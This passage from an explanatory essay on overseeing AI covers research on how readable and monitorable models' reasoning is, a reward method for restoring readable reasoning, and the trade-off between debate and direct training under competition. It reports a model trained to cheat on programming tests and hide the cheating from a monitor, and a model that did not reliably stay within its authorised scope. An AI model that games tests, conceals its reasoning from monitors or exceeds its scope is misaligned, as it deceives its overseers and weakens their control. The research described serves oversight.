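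The researchers trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and tested each with different amounts of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A developer who switches to the smaller model uses more computation per question and sometimes loses a little capability. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding.

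Guan and colleagues also followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early on and then mostly held steady, though it dipped in the middle of one run. This can be consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness makes solutions unreadable, because the two studies used different readers and tasks. Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, a strong model, to look for particular behaviours, while Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. Directly trained reasoning can be readable enough for the first task but not for the second.

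OpenAI has since released test data and code, and added monitorability results to the safety documents for several models, including o3 and GPT-5.4. If other developers do the same, it will be easier to see whether they are giving up readable reasoning for performance.

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reported a way to restore readable reasoning after training has damaged it. The model attempts each problem x several times. For an attempt with reasoning z and output o, the reward is

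$$r=\frac{1}{|o|}\left[\ln \pi(o\mid x,z)-\ln\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o\mid x,z_k)\right],$$

where |o| is the output's length and z_1 to z_n are the reasoning from all n attempts. Suppose there are two attempts, and the first gives a one-token answer. Its own reasoning makes that answer 80% likely, and the other attempt's reasoning makes it 20% likely. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the answer is equally likely after either piece of reasoning, the reward is zero, because the reasoning tells a monitor nothing about which answer will follow. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing what its reasoning means, for example by inventing a private code.

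Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. This made its reasoning less complete and readable on a set of difficult science questions, where a model judge's rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on the AIME and on a broad test of knowledge, so the method's main drawback was longer reasoning.

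In another experiment, they started from a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 1.4% of these. After training with their method, it cheated in 26.6% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 37.4% of these. The share of solutions with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. Honest solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, but this increase isn't evidence that readable reasoning makes models more capable in general, since the starting model had been trained to cheat.

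These methods could make directly trained models more trustworthy with little loss of accuracy, which would remove part of debate's advantage. But monitoring can't fully replace debate, because even if a monitor establishes that a model is honestly trying to recommend a good pension reform, the recommendation may still rest on a mistake that neither has detected.

### Whether developers can wait

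How much is lost by waiting depends on whether the missing answers come late or never. If a technology would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and debate-trained models reach the necessary ability two years later than directly trained ones, waiting loses 4% of the benefits. In that case, Irving and colleagues can reasonably say that waiting preserves most of the value.

Waiting doesn't help if the answer depends on knowledge that no model can explain. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Accepting the design is a gamble, but people who always refuse such proposals give up those designs permanently, and a better debater won't necessarily recover them.

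Developers could also avoid some of the delay by using the directly trained model wherever a program can check its output, and keeping debate for questions where the reasons matter. However, this would leave the hardest questions to the weaker, debate-trained model.

Competition is the larger difficulty, because the 4% figure assumes that nobody else uses the two years to gain a lasting lead. Christiano compares an organisation that relies only on what it can check to a company run entirely by tests of easily measured results. Such a company's software would become impossible to maintain and its customers would lose patience, because nobody was measuring either. A rival that acted on sound but unexplained judgements could overtake it.

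Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 suggests that competition limits how long developers will wait. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the policy that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy covers safeguards in general, but the same reasoning would apply to debate. A developer with a large lead might give up some of it to use a slower training method, but one in a close race probably wouldn't, even if it agreed that the method was safer.

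A developer will sometimes accept a delay in the middle of such a race, as OpenAI did in September. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But OpenAI had test results that showed a specific fault. The third reply requires more restraint, since a developer would have to hold back a model because nobody could explain its answers, even though it had passed its tests.
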